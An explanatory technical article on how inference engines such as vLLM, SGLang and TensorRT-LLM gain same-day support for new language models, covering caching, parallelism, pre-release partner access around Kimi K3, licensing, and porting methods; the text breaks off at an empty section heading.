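# Serving New AI Models on the Day They Are Released: Deployment Automation, Safety Testing and Monitoring

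## What serving a model involves, and what "day zero" means

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, consists mostly of numbers called weights, which are set during training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Serving a model means keeping it running on machines that accept requests over a network and send back answers. The software that does this is called an inference engine. Many data centres use the free engines vLLM and SGLang. The chip maker NVIDIA publishes TensorRT-LLM for its own hardware, and llama.cpp runs models on ordinary computers and phones.

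An engine that runs last month's model may fail on this month's because the new model has parts the engine has no code for. Somebody has to write that code, which engineers call a port. Day-zero support means that working software for serving the model is available on the day the developer releases the model or its weights. To meet that date, engineers have to do the work in the days or weeks before launch, when the developer is also testing the model for safety.

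### One request through a server

Suppose a user asks a chatbot with access to a weather service whether it will rain in Lima. The application sends the server a list of messages and a description of the weather tool. A language model takes one continuous text as input, so the server first combines them using the chat template, an exact text format with markers for where each message starts and who wrote it. Each model family has its own template. If the server gets a marker wrong, nothing crashes, but the model's answers may get worse.

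Next, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens. *How does an LLM work?*, a handbook page from Modular, which sells inference software, defines a token as the smallest unit of language a model processes, which can be a word, part of a word or a single character. Each token has a number, and the engine works with these numbers from then on.

Gordic's *Inside vLLM* traces what happens next through the engine's code as it stood in August 2025. The request joins a queue, and a scheduler picks the requests that will run in the next step, giving priority to those already under way. A new request begins with prefill, a single pass through the model over all the tokens of the prompt. The pass produces logits, which are scores for every token that could come next. The engine then selects the first token of the answer, either by taking the one with the highest score or by drawing at random, with higher-scoring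 tokens more likely to be drawn.

Decode produces every token after the first, and each one requires another pass through the model. The chip has to read the weights from memory again for every pass, so memory speed usually limits decode, whereas computing power usually limits prefill. Engines run many users' requests in the same pass so that they share one read of the weights, and let new requests join between passes.

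During decode the engine feeds in only the latest token. It can do so because it has kept the intermediate results for all the earlier ones in the KV cache (K and V stand for "keys" and "values", the two sets of numbers it stores). vLLM keeps the cache in blocks of 16 tokens by default, so a prompt of 17 tokens takes two blocks. For one layer of a standard model, Gordic gives the size of a block in bytes as

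2 × tokens per block × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

where the 2 stands for keys and values, and the heads are units that work side by side within the layer. With 8 heads of size 128 and two-byte numbers, a block comes to 65,536 bytes. That looks small, but a model with 60 such layers would need about 246 gigabytes to hold one conversation of a million tokens. Several models of 2026 advertise contexts of that length, and their developers have changed the attention mechanism, the part of the model that uses the cache, to make them affordable. The changes make trouble for engines. A model that mixes several kinds of layer, for instance, needs a more complicated cache manager than a standard one.

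Generation stops when the model produces a special end token, when the output reaches a length limit, or when text specified by the caller appears. The engine turns the tokens back into text. In the Lima example, the model's first output is a call to the weather tool, in whatever notation its developer used in training. A parser in the server has to recognise the call and pass it to the application as structured data. The application runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the server. If the beginning of the text is unchanged, the engine can reuse the cache blocks it has already filled. The model then replies with a sentence about the weather.

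### Fitting the model onto chips

SGLang's *Day-0 Model Support* is a dated list of models that the engine could run at launch. It includes a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8, from August 2026, with 2.4 trillion weights, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, from July, with 2.8 trillion. At 16 bits per weight, the Qwen model takes up 4.8 terabytes, far more than any single AI chip can hold.

The Qwen model is a mixture of experts, meaning that it contains many sub-networks, called experts, but uses only a few for each token, so about 95 billion weights are active at a time. This saves computation but doesn't save memory in the same way, because the next token may need different experts and the engine has to keep them all readily accessible. Quantization saves memory by storing each weight with fewer bits. At 4 bits, the model shrinks to 1.2 terabytes but may lose some accuracy.

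That is still too much for one chip, so the engine has to split the model. Smith, in *Project Update*, a 2026 conference talk by one of vLLM's core maintainers, lists five ways in which vLLM can divide the work:

- Tensor parallelism cuts up the large tables of numbers inside each layer and gives every chip a piece. Smith's sample command does this to DeepSeek-V3.1 across eight chips.
- Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a run of consecutive layers.
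- Expert parallelism puts different experts on different chips.
- Context parallelism divides a long input.
- Data parallelism runs copies side by side on different requests.

Operators combine these. A port may work with one number format, chip and way of splitting, and fail with another.

### Open-weight and closed launches

Anyone may download and run the weights of an open-weight model. Hosts, the companies that run models on their own machines and sell access, can therefore all start serving it at the same moment, and each needs an engine that supports it. Google released Gemma 4 on 2 April 2026. That day, vLLM announced support for it on NVIDIA, AMD and Intel chips and on Google's own TPUs, and SGLang lists the model under the same date. *EngineAgent* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper about coding agents that write ports, also records same-day support in llama.cpp for a small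 version of the model.

Launches like this are frequent. SGLang lists 46 entries between 19 January and 5 November 2026, including ten in February. However, the list is promotional and omits models that SGLang supported late. Its oldest dates are also unreliable. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are both listed under 26 March 2025, months after DeepSeek released them.

The weights of a closed model stay with the developer and its chosen partners, and everyone else reaches the model through a service. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) reported their prices on OpenAI's own service at 11:22 that morning, Pacific time. *GPT-6 Astra, Sol, and Luna for production AI agents in Microsoft Foundry* (Moneypenny, 2026), the announcement for Microsoft's cloud, is time-stamped eight minutes later. Netlify, a web-hosting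 company, published *GPT-6 Sol and Luna now available in AI Gateway and Agent Runners* the same day. Its gateway passes requests on to many models through one interface, so it has no engine to port. In Netlify's sample code, the programmer enters "gpt-6-sol" as the name of the model.

Even so, a gateway can add a model after its release day. Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on 9 November, and Microsoft (2026) announced both models in Foundry the same day. ngrok published *Claude Fable 5.2 is in AI Gateway* (2026) on 10 November.

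### Degrees of day zero

"Supported on day zero" can mean only that the weights load and the model generates text. It can also mean that the output matches that of the developer's own software, that the model runs fast enough to be worth selling, that all this is true on more than one kind of chip, or that a business can build on the service. Launch announcements rarely make clear which of these applies.

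Even the lowest degree of day-zero support is far from universal. Huang and colleagues looked at three small models and four engines for phones and other personal devices, and counted the days from each model's release to its first support.

| Model and release date (2026) | llama.cpp | MNN | MLC-LLM | ExecuTorch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B, 2 March | 0 days (CPU) | 0 days (CPU, GPU, NPU) | 6 days (GPU) | 30 days (CPU, text only) |
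| Gemma4-E2B-it, 2 April | 0 days (CPU) | 7 days (CPU) | unsupported | unsupported |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6, 11 May | 0 days (CPU) | unsupported | unsupported | unsupported |

The brackets show the type of processor. A CPU is a device's general-purpose chip, a GPU is its graphics chip, and an NPU is a chip made for neural networks. "Unsupported" means unsupported when the paper came out in November 2026, about six months after the release of MiniCPM-V 4.6.

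If anything, the count understates the delays. It stops at the first verified release or the first public pull request, which is a proposed change to the code, and users may wait longer for a finished version. Three models are also a small sample, and engines for phones have fewer contributors than vLLM, which has more than 2,000 by Smith's count. But the table does show how much "day zero" depends on the engine. Support for Qwen3.5-2B arrived anywhere from the same day to a month later, and after that month ExecuTorch still could not take images.

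When an engine adds support for a model, the processors it covers matter as much as the date. Both llama.cpp and MNN supported Qwen3.5-2B immediately, but llama.cpp supported it only on the CPU, while MNN supported it on three kinds of processor. Huang and colleagues divide the work of an engine into an input level (chat template and tokenizer), a graph level (which computations happen in which order) and an operator level (the code that carries out each computation on a particular chip). Much of the operator level must be rewritten for each kind of chip, so an engine can support a model on one kind and not on another.

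An engine can often run a model before it runs it correctly, and this delay is harder to see from outside. In October 2025 vLLM published an account of debugging tool calls by Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot model. The engine could already run the model, but some of its tool calls came out malformed, which a user who only chatted with it might never have noticed. The causes included a mismatch over the chat template and the handling of a setting that adds the marker for the start of the model's turn.

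Making a model run fast takes even longer. vLLM announced support for gpt-oss, OpenAI's pair of open-weight models, on 5 August 2025. Almost six months later, on 1 February 2026, it described new work with NVIDIA to make the same models run faster on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. A host that launched on the first day was selling a slower, and probably more expensive, service than the same chips could later provide.

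Closed models can also be only partly available on release day. When Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026, Yun (2026) announced on the AWS News Blog that it was available "today" on Amazon's Bedrock service, in two regions, Northern Virginia and Stockholm. An update the same day corrected the model's identifier in the sample code and added that console support on one of Bedrock's engines was "coming soon". In *Claude Fable 5 is now available on Databricks*, Bilal, Zhou and colleagues explained just below the headline that the model would reach the three clouds on which Databricks runs "over the next week". Both announcements were true, but a company in Singapore might still have had to wait to use the model in its product.

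Same-day support existed before 2026. On 23 July 2024, the day Meta released Llama 3.1, the vLLM project announced that its engine could serve the model. One engine's support for one very prominent launch is weak evidence of the usual wait in 2024. The project's blog has no posts from 2023 about support for a new model, only posts about the launch of vLLM and a speed comparison with a rival.

### From frozen checkpoint to monitoring

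The work begins when the developer freezes the checkpoint, or saved version of the weights, that it intends to release. Porting and safety testing can both start then, and they often overlap. In outline, the tasks are as follows.

1. The developer gives the checkpoint, or at least the model's design, to selected outsiders before the release. For an open-weight model these are mainly engine maintainers, chip makers and hosts; for a closed one, cloud partners.
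2. Engineers, often with the help of coding agents, write the port.
3. They check that the served model behaves like the developer's own copy, with the number formats and chips that customers will use.
4. The developer and outside testers look for dangerous abilities and try to get around the safeguards, the filters, account checks and other measures that limit harm.
5. Hosts load the weights onto their machines and warm up the engine.
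6. The operator of a closed model can let users in by stages and return them to the older model if something goes wrong. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and cannot call back the copies that others have downloaded.
7. Developers and hosts watch the running service for faults and misuse, though a developer has no view of open weights running on somebody else's machines.

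## Getting access before release

Anyone can start porting a model once its weights are public, but starting then is too late to serve a model with a new design the same day. In a post about Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, vLLM (2026) wrote that day-zero support "is rarely one pull request written after a release announcement".

### What outsiders need early

Engineers can start with only a description of the model's architecture, which they can use to plan the KV cache and write kernels, the small programs that carry out each computation on a chip. With the configuration, tokenizer and chat template, they can build the part of the server that turns messages into tokens and back. But they need a real checkpoint, running on as many chips as customers will use, to check whether the model's answers are right.

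They also need a checkpoint to make the model fast. In speculative decoding, a small draft model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass. The draft model must be trained on the large model's internal results. Baseten, which sold access to Kimi K3 from the day its weights came out, says in *How to build a day-0 API for Kimi K3* that this training requires a copy of the large model that already runs at a reasonable speed.

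An engine team that gets the weights early can have a large speedup ready on release day. vLLM's launch-day post, *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), reports a single-user speed of 118 tokens per second without a draft model and 370 with one. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) reports about 113 and 423 for SGLang. The two teams used different draft models and test conditions, so these figures can't be used to tell which engine was faster.

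Some models need much less preparation. Qwen3.8 has the same architecture as Qwen3.5, so vLLM could run it without architecture-specific changes. NVIDIA and AMD still worked with the vLLM team on faster kernels, and the hosting companies DigitalOcean and Together AI helped with early testing.

Model developers now often take part when an engine launches support for their models. In October and November 2026, vLLM published day-zero posts that Mistral, Reflection and Thinking Machines co-wrote about their own new models. A company that co-writes a launch-day post has almost certainly been working with the engine team for some time.

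### Who had Kimi K3 before the public

K3 is an unusually well-documented case because the developer, both engine teams and a host all described their part in it. Moonshot unveiled the model on 16 July 2026 (Fortune, 2026) and began selling access through its own apps and service that day. In *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI promised the full weights "by July 27, 2026" and said it was working with inference partners and open-source maintainers on the technical details.

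Partners received different things. Moonshot gave architecture details to the vLLM maintainers and to Inferact, a company that the vLLM team founded. Moonshot also contributed a first version of the port and an implementation of prefix caching, which reuses stored results when the beginning of a text is unchanged. K3's attention layers make that reuse difficult. NVIDIA and AMD wrote kernels for their own chips. Baseten got the weights from Moonshot and worked with pre-release builds of vLLM from Inferact and of SGLang from RadixArk, the company that SGLang's developers founded.

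A host could join vLLM's early tests only if both Moonshot and the vLLM/Inferact team approved. vLLM said this brought in feedback from production systems without spreading the unreleased files widely. Approved hosts ran the same code that the project was preparing to publish and tested the whole service, including how it handled failures. vLLM later named Alibaba Cloud, Baseten, DigitalOcean and Modal among its inference partners for the launch.

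Moonshot's caching code also stayed private until the weights came out. A port reveals a model's layers, their sizes and the format of its messages, which is a good reason to hold back code as well as weights. This mattered less for K3 after 16 July, because Moonshot had by then published an outline of the design. Leaked weights would have been far more serious, because nobody can recall them. The main protection vLLM described was the small number of partners. It didn't mention contracts, penalties or ways of tracing a leaked copy, so it is hard to judge how well the arrangement would have worked against someone determined to leak.

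The approval process also gave Inferact some commercial power, because a host that it turned down would have had to wait for the public code. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, report that Inferact has raised hundreds of millions of dollars. So a company with investors had a say in which hosts could prepare for a new version of a free engine before its release. None of the launch accounts suggests that Inferact abused this power.

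### Announcing first and releasing later

vLLM proposed the eleven-day gap between the announcement and the release of the weights, and Moonshot agreed. In the last days before a launch, a developer is still finishing its products, evaluations, safety work and documentation, and a problem with any of these can change the date. If the weights and the engine support have to be released at the same time, volunteers and outside companies work towards a deadline that keeps changing.

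If the developer sets separate dates for its own launch and the release of the weights, it can finish the launch before freezing the checkpoint, configuration and tokenizer. The engine team can then test against the same files that users will download. The public also gets a definite date instead of "coming soon". Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3* (2026), a page on the site where Moonshot planned to post the weights, had a countdown clock.

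The state of the port in the week before the release supports vLLM's argument. Basic serving worked, but the team was still checking the numerical accuracy of prefill. Tool calls, reasoning output and the larger set-ups that run prefill and decode on separate machines were still in final testing. If Moonshot had published the weights on 16 July, vLLM would probably have had to launch late or with much less testing.

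Separating the announcement from the release of the weights also has drawbacks. As The Next Web's *Moonshot unveils Kimi K3, the world's largest open AI model* pointed out, no outside researcher could confirm the model's size or reproduce its scores until the weights arrived. The gap also gave Moonshot a commercial advantage that vLLM left out of its explanation. Moonshot's announcement offered K3 only through the company's own products and service, so for eleven days it had the market for its open-weight model largely to itself. Other developers may find this advantage a better reason to copy the timetable than the convenience of engine maintainers, though they could also use the interval for more safety testing.

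The delay between a model's launch and the release of its weights also makes "day zero" a more flexible term. vLLM supported K3 on the day Moonshot released the weights, which was eleven days after customers could first use the model. vLLM could still have called its support day-zero if Moonshot had waited two months to release the weights.

### What was ready on 27 July

The Kimi K3 weights arrived on time. LLM Gateway's *Kimi K3 Open Weights Are Out* (2026) dates their release to the evening of 26 July in the United States, when it was already 27 July in Beijing. vLLM and SGLang both announced support on the 27th. That day, Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the files came to 1.56 terabytes and that seven providers already offered the model through OpenRouter, a gateway. SGLang's developers thanked Google Cloud, Nebius, DeepInfra and four other companies for serving K3 on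 their engine.

In its preview, vLLM had promised working model code, ready-made software images, tested instructions for NVIDIA chips and an "initial" version for AMD. It delivered these, with several limitations that vLLM listed in the launch post:

- Users had to run the project's Docker images, packages that contain the engine together with the software it depends on. An ordinary installation didn't work yet, partly because K3 support relied on unreleased versions of other programs.
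- Prefix caching was off by default, although it normally is on, because the team was still changing the design. Users had to switch it on themselves.
- K3 occasionally wrote a tool call in a form that its parser didn't expect, and the application then received an empty result. vLLM advised users to check for this and retry.
- The AMD version worked but needed more tuning.

Overlooking the caching default could be expensive. Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens, or $0.30 when it can reuse stored results, and reports a reuse rate above 90% in coding work. At 90%, the average price is $0.57 per million. These are Moonshot's prices, not a host's costs, but they give an idea of how much computation a server repeats without prefix caching.

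Other problems came to light after the launch. vLLM's set-up guide, *Kimi K3*, now recommends a newer image for AMD's MI355X because the launch image lacks fixes for speculative decoding and for the model's experts. vLLM had listed NVIDIA's Hopper generation as supported at launch, but in *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a user with sixteen Hopper chips reports that a memory bug stopped vLLM's image from loading the weights, and that SGLang worked on the same machines. This is only one user's experience, but most of the official instructions were written for newer chips, so Hopper owners were likely to run into problems that the launch team hadn't seen.

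### Permission to sell the model

A host that has the weights and a working engine may still not be allowed to sell access. K3's licence requires any company that sells access to language models to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot AI before using K3 commercially, if the company and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any twelve consecutive months. A gateway that only relays requests to other hosts doesn't count as selling access.

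This is stricter than Moonshot's earlier terms. Willison points out that the July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 only asked the largest commercial users to display the model's name. Under the K3 terms, a large host that wanted to sell the model on 27 July needed Moonshot's agreement as well as a port, so Moonshot could influence who launched on time even after the weights were public.

Being on time matters to a host because there is little else to compete on at first. Most of the seven providers on OpenRouter charged the same as Moonshot, so customers will choose by speed, reliability and who has the model at all. Part of the head start disappears at launch. Inferact published its draft model that day, and Baseten contributed its fixes to the open-source engines. But Baseten had also used the preview period to tune its in-house engine, and a host that began on 27 July couldn't download the results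 of that work.

### Closed models on several clouds

With a closed model, the developer decides who may hold a copy of the weights. It can give one to a cloud company, which then runs the servers. The cloud company's engineers have to load the model, adapt their software and test it before launch, much as Baseten did with K3. Alternatively, the developer can run the servers itself while the cloud company handles accounts and billing and forwards requests, and customers may not notice the difference. The cloud company then doesn't have to get the model running on its own servers, but it still has to add the model to its catalogue and check that requests go through.

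Either way, the cloud provider has to know about the launch in advance and keep it secret until the agreed time. Microsoft could not have set up its GPT-6 service in the eight minutes between the news report of the prices and its own announcement.

Gateway operators have the least to do. To offer a model through its developer's service, they need the exact name that the service expects, the price, and any new settings or limits. Netlify's *GPT-6.1 Sol now available in AI Gateway and Agent Runners* announced the model on 29 September 2026, a week after Netlify added its predecessor, GPT-6 Sol. Netlify handles keys, caching and request limits, and the programmer only has to enter the model's name.

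Developers publish these details at launch, so a gateway without early access can still be nearly on time. That may be why ngrok was only a day late with Claude Fable 5.2. A cloud that runs the model on its own machines can't catch up as quickly.

### Unequal starts for chip makers

If a chip maker is late to port a new model, customers try it first on somebody else's chips. The launch of DeepSeek-V4 on 24 April 2026 shows how uneven the start can be for chip makers. That day, Huawei announced that its full range of Ascend supernodes, which are large groups of linked AI chips, supported V4. CGTN's *DeepSeek unveils new AI model adapted for Huawei chips* (2026) attributes this support to close coordination between model and chip technologies. The claim was Huawei's own, and CGTN is a Chinese state broadcaster.

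TrendForce's *Huawei Ascend, Cambricon and Hygon Completed Day 0 Adaptation to DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that Cambricon, Hygon and Moore Threads, like Huawei, supported DeepSeek-V4 on the day it was released. It calls this the first time that Chinese chip makers as a group had supported a new model on release day. Several others supported only V4-Flash, the smaller of the two models. The article gives no measurements of how well any of these versions ran.

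Shan and colleagues examined the launch more closely for the research firm SemiAnalysis. V4-Pro ran on NVIDIA chips with both vLLM and SGLang as soon as DeepSeek released it. Huawei published optimised code and benchmark figures the same day, and part of DeepSeek's own service ran on Huawei chips from the start. Huawei could hardly have done this without having the model beforehand. V4-Pro also ran on AMD's MI355X, but it produced only one or two tokens per second for each user, slower than most people read. The MI355X also couldn't use the weights in the number format DeepSeek had released.

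These results are poor evidence of who got early access. TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's own engine, failed on V4-Pro with its default settings because part of its code was written for a smaller model, even though vLLM and SGLang ran V4-Pro on NVIDIA's chips. Shan and colleagues thought AMD's difficulties were probably due to less mature software, which could have caused a slow start even with plenty of notice.

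A chip maker can also benefit from someone else's early access. In a post on V4, LMSYS (2026) thanked DeepSeek for "the Day-0 collaboration", and vLLM thanked DeepSeek's leadership for its trust. vLLM's V4 code mainly targeted NVIDIA chips, so NVIDIA's customers benefited from the engine teams' preparation whether or not NVIDIA had early access too. Chip makers can also add support through plug-ins, without waiting for vLLM's maintainers to write it. Plug-ins supported V4 on both Ascend and Cambricon chips.

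AMD closed much of the gap after the launch. By day 26, its engineers had raised throughput on the MI355X more than a hundredfold, mostly by replacing slow general-purpose code with kernels written for the chip.

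## Making an inference engine run a new architecture

Engineers who get early access to a model first have to find out how much of it their engine can already run. Sometimes the engine can run all of it, but Kimi K3 was close to the opposite extreme. LMSYS wrote that the model's design departs from convention "in almost every place a serving stack has assumptions".

### What a port may have to change

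K3 shows how many parts of an engine a single port can involve:

- Configuration and weight loading. A model's configuration file names its architecture and gives the number and size of its layers. The engine has to match each block of weights to its own code and cut the blocks up if several chips share the model. K3's vision component doesn't divide evenly among eight chips, so vLLM puts a full copy on each one by default.
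- Layers. In most models, each layer adds its result to a running total. In K3, each layer instead takes a weighted mix of results from earlier layers. SGLang's standard code for connecting layers couldn't handle this, so its developers wrote separate code for K3.
- Attention and cache. Only 24 of K3's 93 layers use ordinary attention, also called full attention. The other 69 use Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), which keeps a state of fixed size instead of a cache that grows with the text. The engine has to manage both kinds of memory and keep them in step.
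- Expert routing. K3 uses 16 of 896 experts for each token, where its predecessor K2.5 used 8 of 384. The experts also work on a compressed form of the data and apply a new activation function (a simple formula inside each expert). None of SGLang's existing expert kernels worked unchanged.
- Low-level chip code. New layers need new kernels, and vLLM has separate NVIDIA and AMD versions of K3 where the chips differ.
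- Quantization formats. Baseten often converts a new model to NVFP4, a 4-bit format for NVIDIA chips, but K3 came in another 4-bit format, MXFP4, which Baseten could use directly. vLLM's fast MXFP4 code didn't support K3's activation function, and without an extension the engine would have fallen back to slower code.
- Chat template and parsers. A template is usually a short script that produces text. K3's is a Python program that produces tokens directly. vLLM had to reproduce it in two programming languages and make sure that nothing a user typed could pass for one of the model's control markers. It also needed a parser to separate K3's reasoning, answers and tool calls.

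Mistakes in these parts can corrupt a model's answers without crashing the server. For example, vLLM's set-up guide for Moonshot AI's model warns against using one AMD setting on its own, because the kernels may then use a different weight layout from the one vLLM has prepared.

Even a small model can require a large port. Huang and colleagues report that MNN's developers changed 42 files and more than 4,200 lines to support Qwen3.5-2B, which has about two billion weights. The changes covered model conversion and execution, with code for both CPUs and GPUs. ExecuTorch's developers changed 20 files and just over 1,000 lines for their text-only CPU port. The amount of work depended much more on how many new features and processors the port covered than on the model's size.

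### Writing the port by hand

To port a model by hand, engineers start from the developer's reference code and rewrite each layer with the engine's own components, using its cache and its ways of dividing work among chips. Once the model gives the right answers, they measure which code is slowest and replace it.

LMSYS published a detailed record of this tuning for K3. SGLang's first working version produced 44.3 tokens per second for a single user, without speculative decoding. Each token required hundreds of small kernels, and starting them took a lot of time. The engineers fused, or combined, kernels, and after each change they compared the speed and checked the model's score on a set of school mathematics problems. After fifteen rounds, the speed was 112.5 tokens per second.

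| Type of change | Gain in tokens per second |
|---|---|
| Removing kernel launches and copies | 19.9 |
| Kernels from NVIDIA, or developed with it | 10.3 |
| Faster communication between chips | 27.6 |
| More fusion, and running independent steps at the same time | 10.4 |

Some of the intermediate speeds are estimates, so the split is approximate. Communication gave the largest gain because all the chips have to wait for it. Saving a microsecond of communication shortened the whole step by a microsecond, but saving one in a kernel that ran alongside other work shortened it by only about a tenth of a microsecond. Engineers can find such savings by studying one model on one set of machines, but much of the resulting code is of little use elsewhere. SGLang's communication code, for instance, relied on features of NVIDIA's links between chips.

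Hand-written code also gives engineers more chances to make subtle mistakes. An early version of SGLang's speculative decoding for K3 recalculated one value with a slightly different formula from the one in the main code. The outputs looked correct, but the state inside the KDA layers was slowly drifting from its proper value.

The main advantage of writing a port by hand is that it can support anything the engineers can program, including kinds of layer that no engine has run before. It also usually gives the best speed. But each engine needs its own port, often with different kernels for each chip, and somebody has to maintain all of it. Tuning continued after K3's launch, as it did with gpt-oss. vLLM's *All Posts* lists several later articles about K3's performance, including one subtitled "The Road to 2.8× Throughput".

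### Reusing the Transformers definition

Hugging Face maintains Transformers, a free library with readable Python definitions of more than 450 model architectures. Engineers have long consulted these definitions when porting models to inference engines. In April 2025, vLLM (2025) announced that it could run the definitions directly, and SGLang added a similar feature in June. Hugging Face's *Transformers as modeling backend* describes the aim as a single model definition that works in any inference server.

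vLLM uses the Transformers version automatically if it has no code of its own for a model. vLLM's *Supported Models* and a later post by Hugging Face staff explain how this works:

1. vLLM reads the configuration file and loads the model's Python code from Transformers. If the operator allows it, vLLM can also load code that comes with the model.
2. It checks that the code follows certain conventions. For example, attention layers have to call attention through a standard interface, and a mixture of experts has to store its experts in a form that vLLM recognises.
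3. It connects that interface to its own attention code, so the model can use vLLM's KV cache.
4. It searches the model's computations for familiar patterns and rewrites them to use faster fused operations. The same patterns can also show it how to divide the model among several chips.

The last and most recent step made the largest difference to speed. Hugging Face's *Transformers backend integration in SGLang* (2025) acknowledged that Transformers models ran more slowly than SGLang's own versions. In *Native-speed vLLM transformers modeling backend*, Mellor and Lysandre (2026) compared the improved vLLM backend with hand-written code on three Qwen3 models: a 4-billion-weight model on one GPU, a 32-billion-weight model on two, and a 235-billion-weight mixture of experts on eight. The Transformers version matched or beat the hand-written one each time. vLLM's documentation makes the slightly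 weaker claim that performance will be within 5% of a dedicated version.

All three test models belong to one well-known family that vLLM already supported, and Hugging Face was testing its own software. But vLLM's maintainers trust the backend enough that they replaced their own code with it for Olmo, Mistral Large 3 and several other models in version 0.26.0, in July 2026. The maintainers now have less code to look after, and model developers can use the same model definition for training and serving.

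The backend's main weakness is that it works best for fairly conventional models. vLLM's documentation lists support for full attention and for sliding-window attention, in which a layer looks only at recent tokens. In July 2026 the backend couldn't run models with linear attention, the family of methods that includes KDA, though Mellor and Lysandre said support was coming soon. They also warned that code shipped with a model rather than in the library was unlikely to follow the necessary conventions. Vision models could take images but not video.

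According to SGLang's *transformers fallback*, SGLang's version supports most of the engine's quantization methods but not GGUF, the file format that llama.cpp uses. A 2026 pull request to SGLang proposed a more general backend that could split models across chips and run mixture-of-experts and vision models.

Without this route, a less popular model may not be supported at all. Helium, a small model from the French laboratory Kyutai, had no dedicated port in either vLLM or SGLang when they introduced their Transformers backends, but both could run it from its Transformers definition.

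### Compiling the model automatically

AutoDeploy, a beta feature of TensorRT-LLM, also starts from the Transformers code, but it transforms the model much more thoroughly. NVIDIA describes the process as follows:

1. A PyTorch tool records the model's computations as a graph, a map of every operation and the data that passes between them.
2. AutoDeploy looks for groups of operations that form a familiar component, such as attention or a mixture of experts, and replaces each group with a single standard operation.
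3. It divides the model among chips, using general rules or hints in the Transformers code. It also fuses operations and inserts faster kernels.
4. It replaces the simple attention operations, which can only process a whole prompt at once, with versions that use TensorRT-LLM's cache.
5. It runs general-purpose compilers on the result and hands the model to the TensorRT-LLM runtime, which provides batching, speculative decoding and other standard features.

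Engineers can also write a kernel by hand and mark it as a custom operation, which the compiler leaves unchanged. This lets them handle one unusual layer themselves without porting the whole model.

NVIDIA says AutoDeploy supports more than 100 text models, with early support for vision models. That number can't be compared with the 450 architectures in Transformers, because several models can share one architecture and vLLM's backend can't run everything in the library. The layers AutoDeploy can handle with a cache are a better guide to what it can run: ordinary attention, causal convolution, and the recurrent layers Mamba2 and DeltaNet. It can run models that combine these layers in any arrangement, including some that vLLM's Transformers backend couldn't run in July 2026.

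NVIDIA's best evidence for the compiler's speed comes from Nemotron 3 Nano, a mixture of experts that combines different kinds of layer. On one B200 chip, the compiled model performed about as well as a version that engineers had tuned by hand. It reached up to 350 tokens per second for one user, or up to 13,000 in total when serving many. NVIDIA says that getting the model running took days, while tuning one like it by hand would typically take weeks. However, Nemotron is NVIDIA's own model, and a test on one chip can't show how well AutoDeploy divides a model among many. For K3, hand-tuning helped most with communication between chips.

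NVIDIA also reports that AutoDeploy made Nemotron-Flash 3B faster than Qwen2.5 3B, a popular model with heavily tuned code. This is much weaker evidence, because Nemotron-Flash has a different architecture and might have been faster anyway. Engineers also had to add support for DeltaNet layers before AutoDeploy could run the model, though the compiler can reuse that work for other models.

vLLM's developers had a less happy experience with automatic fusion, though with a different tool. For earlier models with K3's type of full attention, they relied heavily on PyTorch's compiler to fuse small kernels. This slowed the engine's startup and left many kernels unfused. For K3 they did the fusion by hand, with one version for prefill and another for decode.

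### Two similar models, two very different ports

Qwen3.8 and Kimi K3 are similar in size and have almost the same mix of layers. Both have 69 linear-attention layers, and Qwen3.8 has 23 full-attention layers while K3 has 24.

vLLM could run Qwen3.8 with its existing code for Qwen3.5, so the remaining work was mostly about cost and speed. For example, vLLM reports that Inferact produced 4-bit versions that fit on a single server, while the official weights needed at least two.

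K3 needed new code for most of the parts listed earlier. The most awkward change was a new design for prefix caching, which the vLLM team says helps all models that mix full and linear attention. Qwen3.8 came out a few weeks later, so it may have benefited from some of the work on K3.

### Why a recurrent state is hard to reuse

With ordinary attention, an engine can reuse a cached prefix up to any token, because each token's cache entry depends only on that token and the ones before it, and never changes.

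A KDA layer is recurrent, which means that it updates the same state again and again as it reads:

new state = f(previous state, current token)

After 4,200 tokens, the state combines information from all 4,200. The engine can't remove the last 200, because it can't run the calculation backwards. To continue from token 4,000, it needs a copy of the state from exactly that point. vLLM (2026) explains in a post about similar models that each block of recurrent cache is a complete snapshot of the state, not a group of entries for separate tokens.

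Snapshots are large, so the obvious solution of saving one every few tokens would take a lot of space. LMSYS puts a snapshot at about 54 megabytes when K3 is split across eight chips, compared with 27 kilobytes for one token's ordinary cache entries. One snapshot therefore takes as much space as the entries for about 2,000 tokens. For a prompt of 100,000 tokens, saving a snapshot every 16 tokens, vLLM's usual block size, would take about 340 gigabytes, compared with 2.7 gigabytes for the ordinary entries.

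vLLM's method of managing memory caused a further problem. The engine divides its cache memory into blocks of equal size, which have to be large enough for a recurrent state. vLLM's *Hybrid KV Cache Manager*, a design document from before the K3 work, explains that the engine increases the number of tokens in each attention block until

tokens per block × bytes per token ≥ bytes per recurrent state

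where both sizes are for one layer. In K3's case a block could cover several thousand tokens. vLLM could only reuse whole blocks, so two prompts might share thousands of tokens and still have nothing that the engine could reuse.

For K3, vLLM separated three settings that had previously been tied together:

- The physical block size determines how the engine allocates memory. Blocks can stay large.
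- The scheduler alignment determines where the engine has to pause while reading a prompt. At these points all the layers have processed exactly the same tokens, so the engine can save a state that matches the ordinary cache entries.
- The prefix-match unit determines how often the engine checks for shared text. At each interval it computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the whole prompt up to that point, and looks for the same hash in its cache. The set-up guide uses an interval of 128 tokens on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips.

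With these changes, the engine can save a state partway through a large block and find it again later.

### Two prompts with the same beginning

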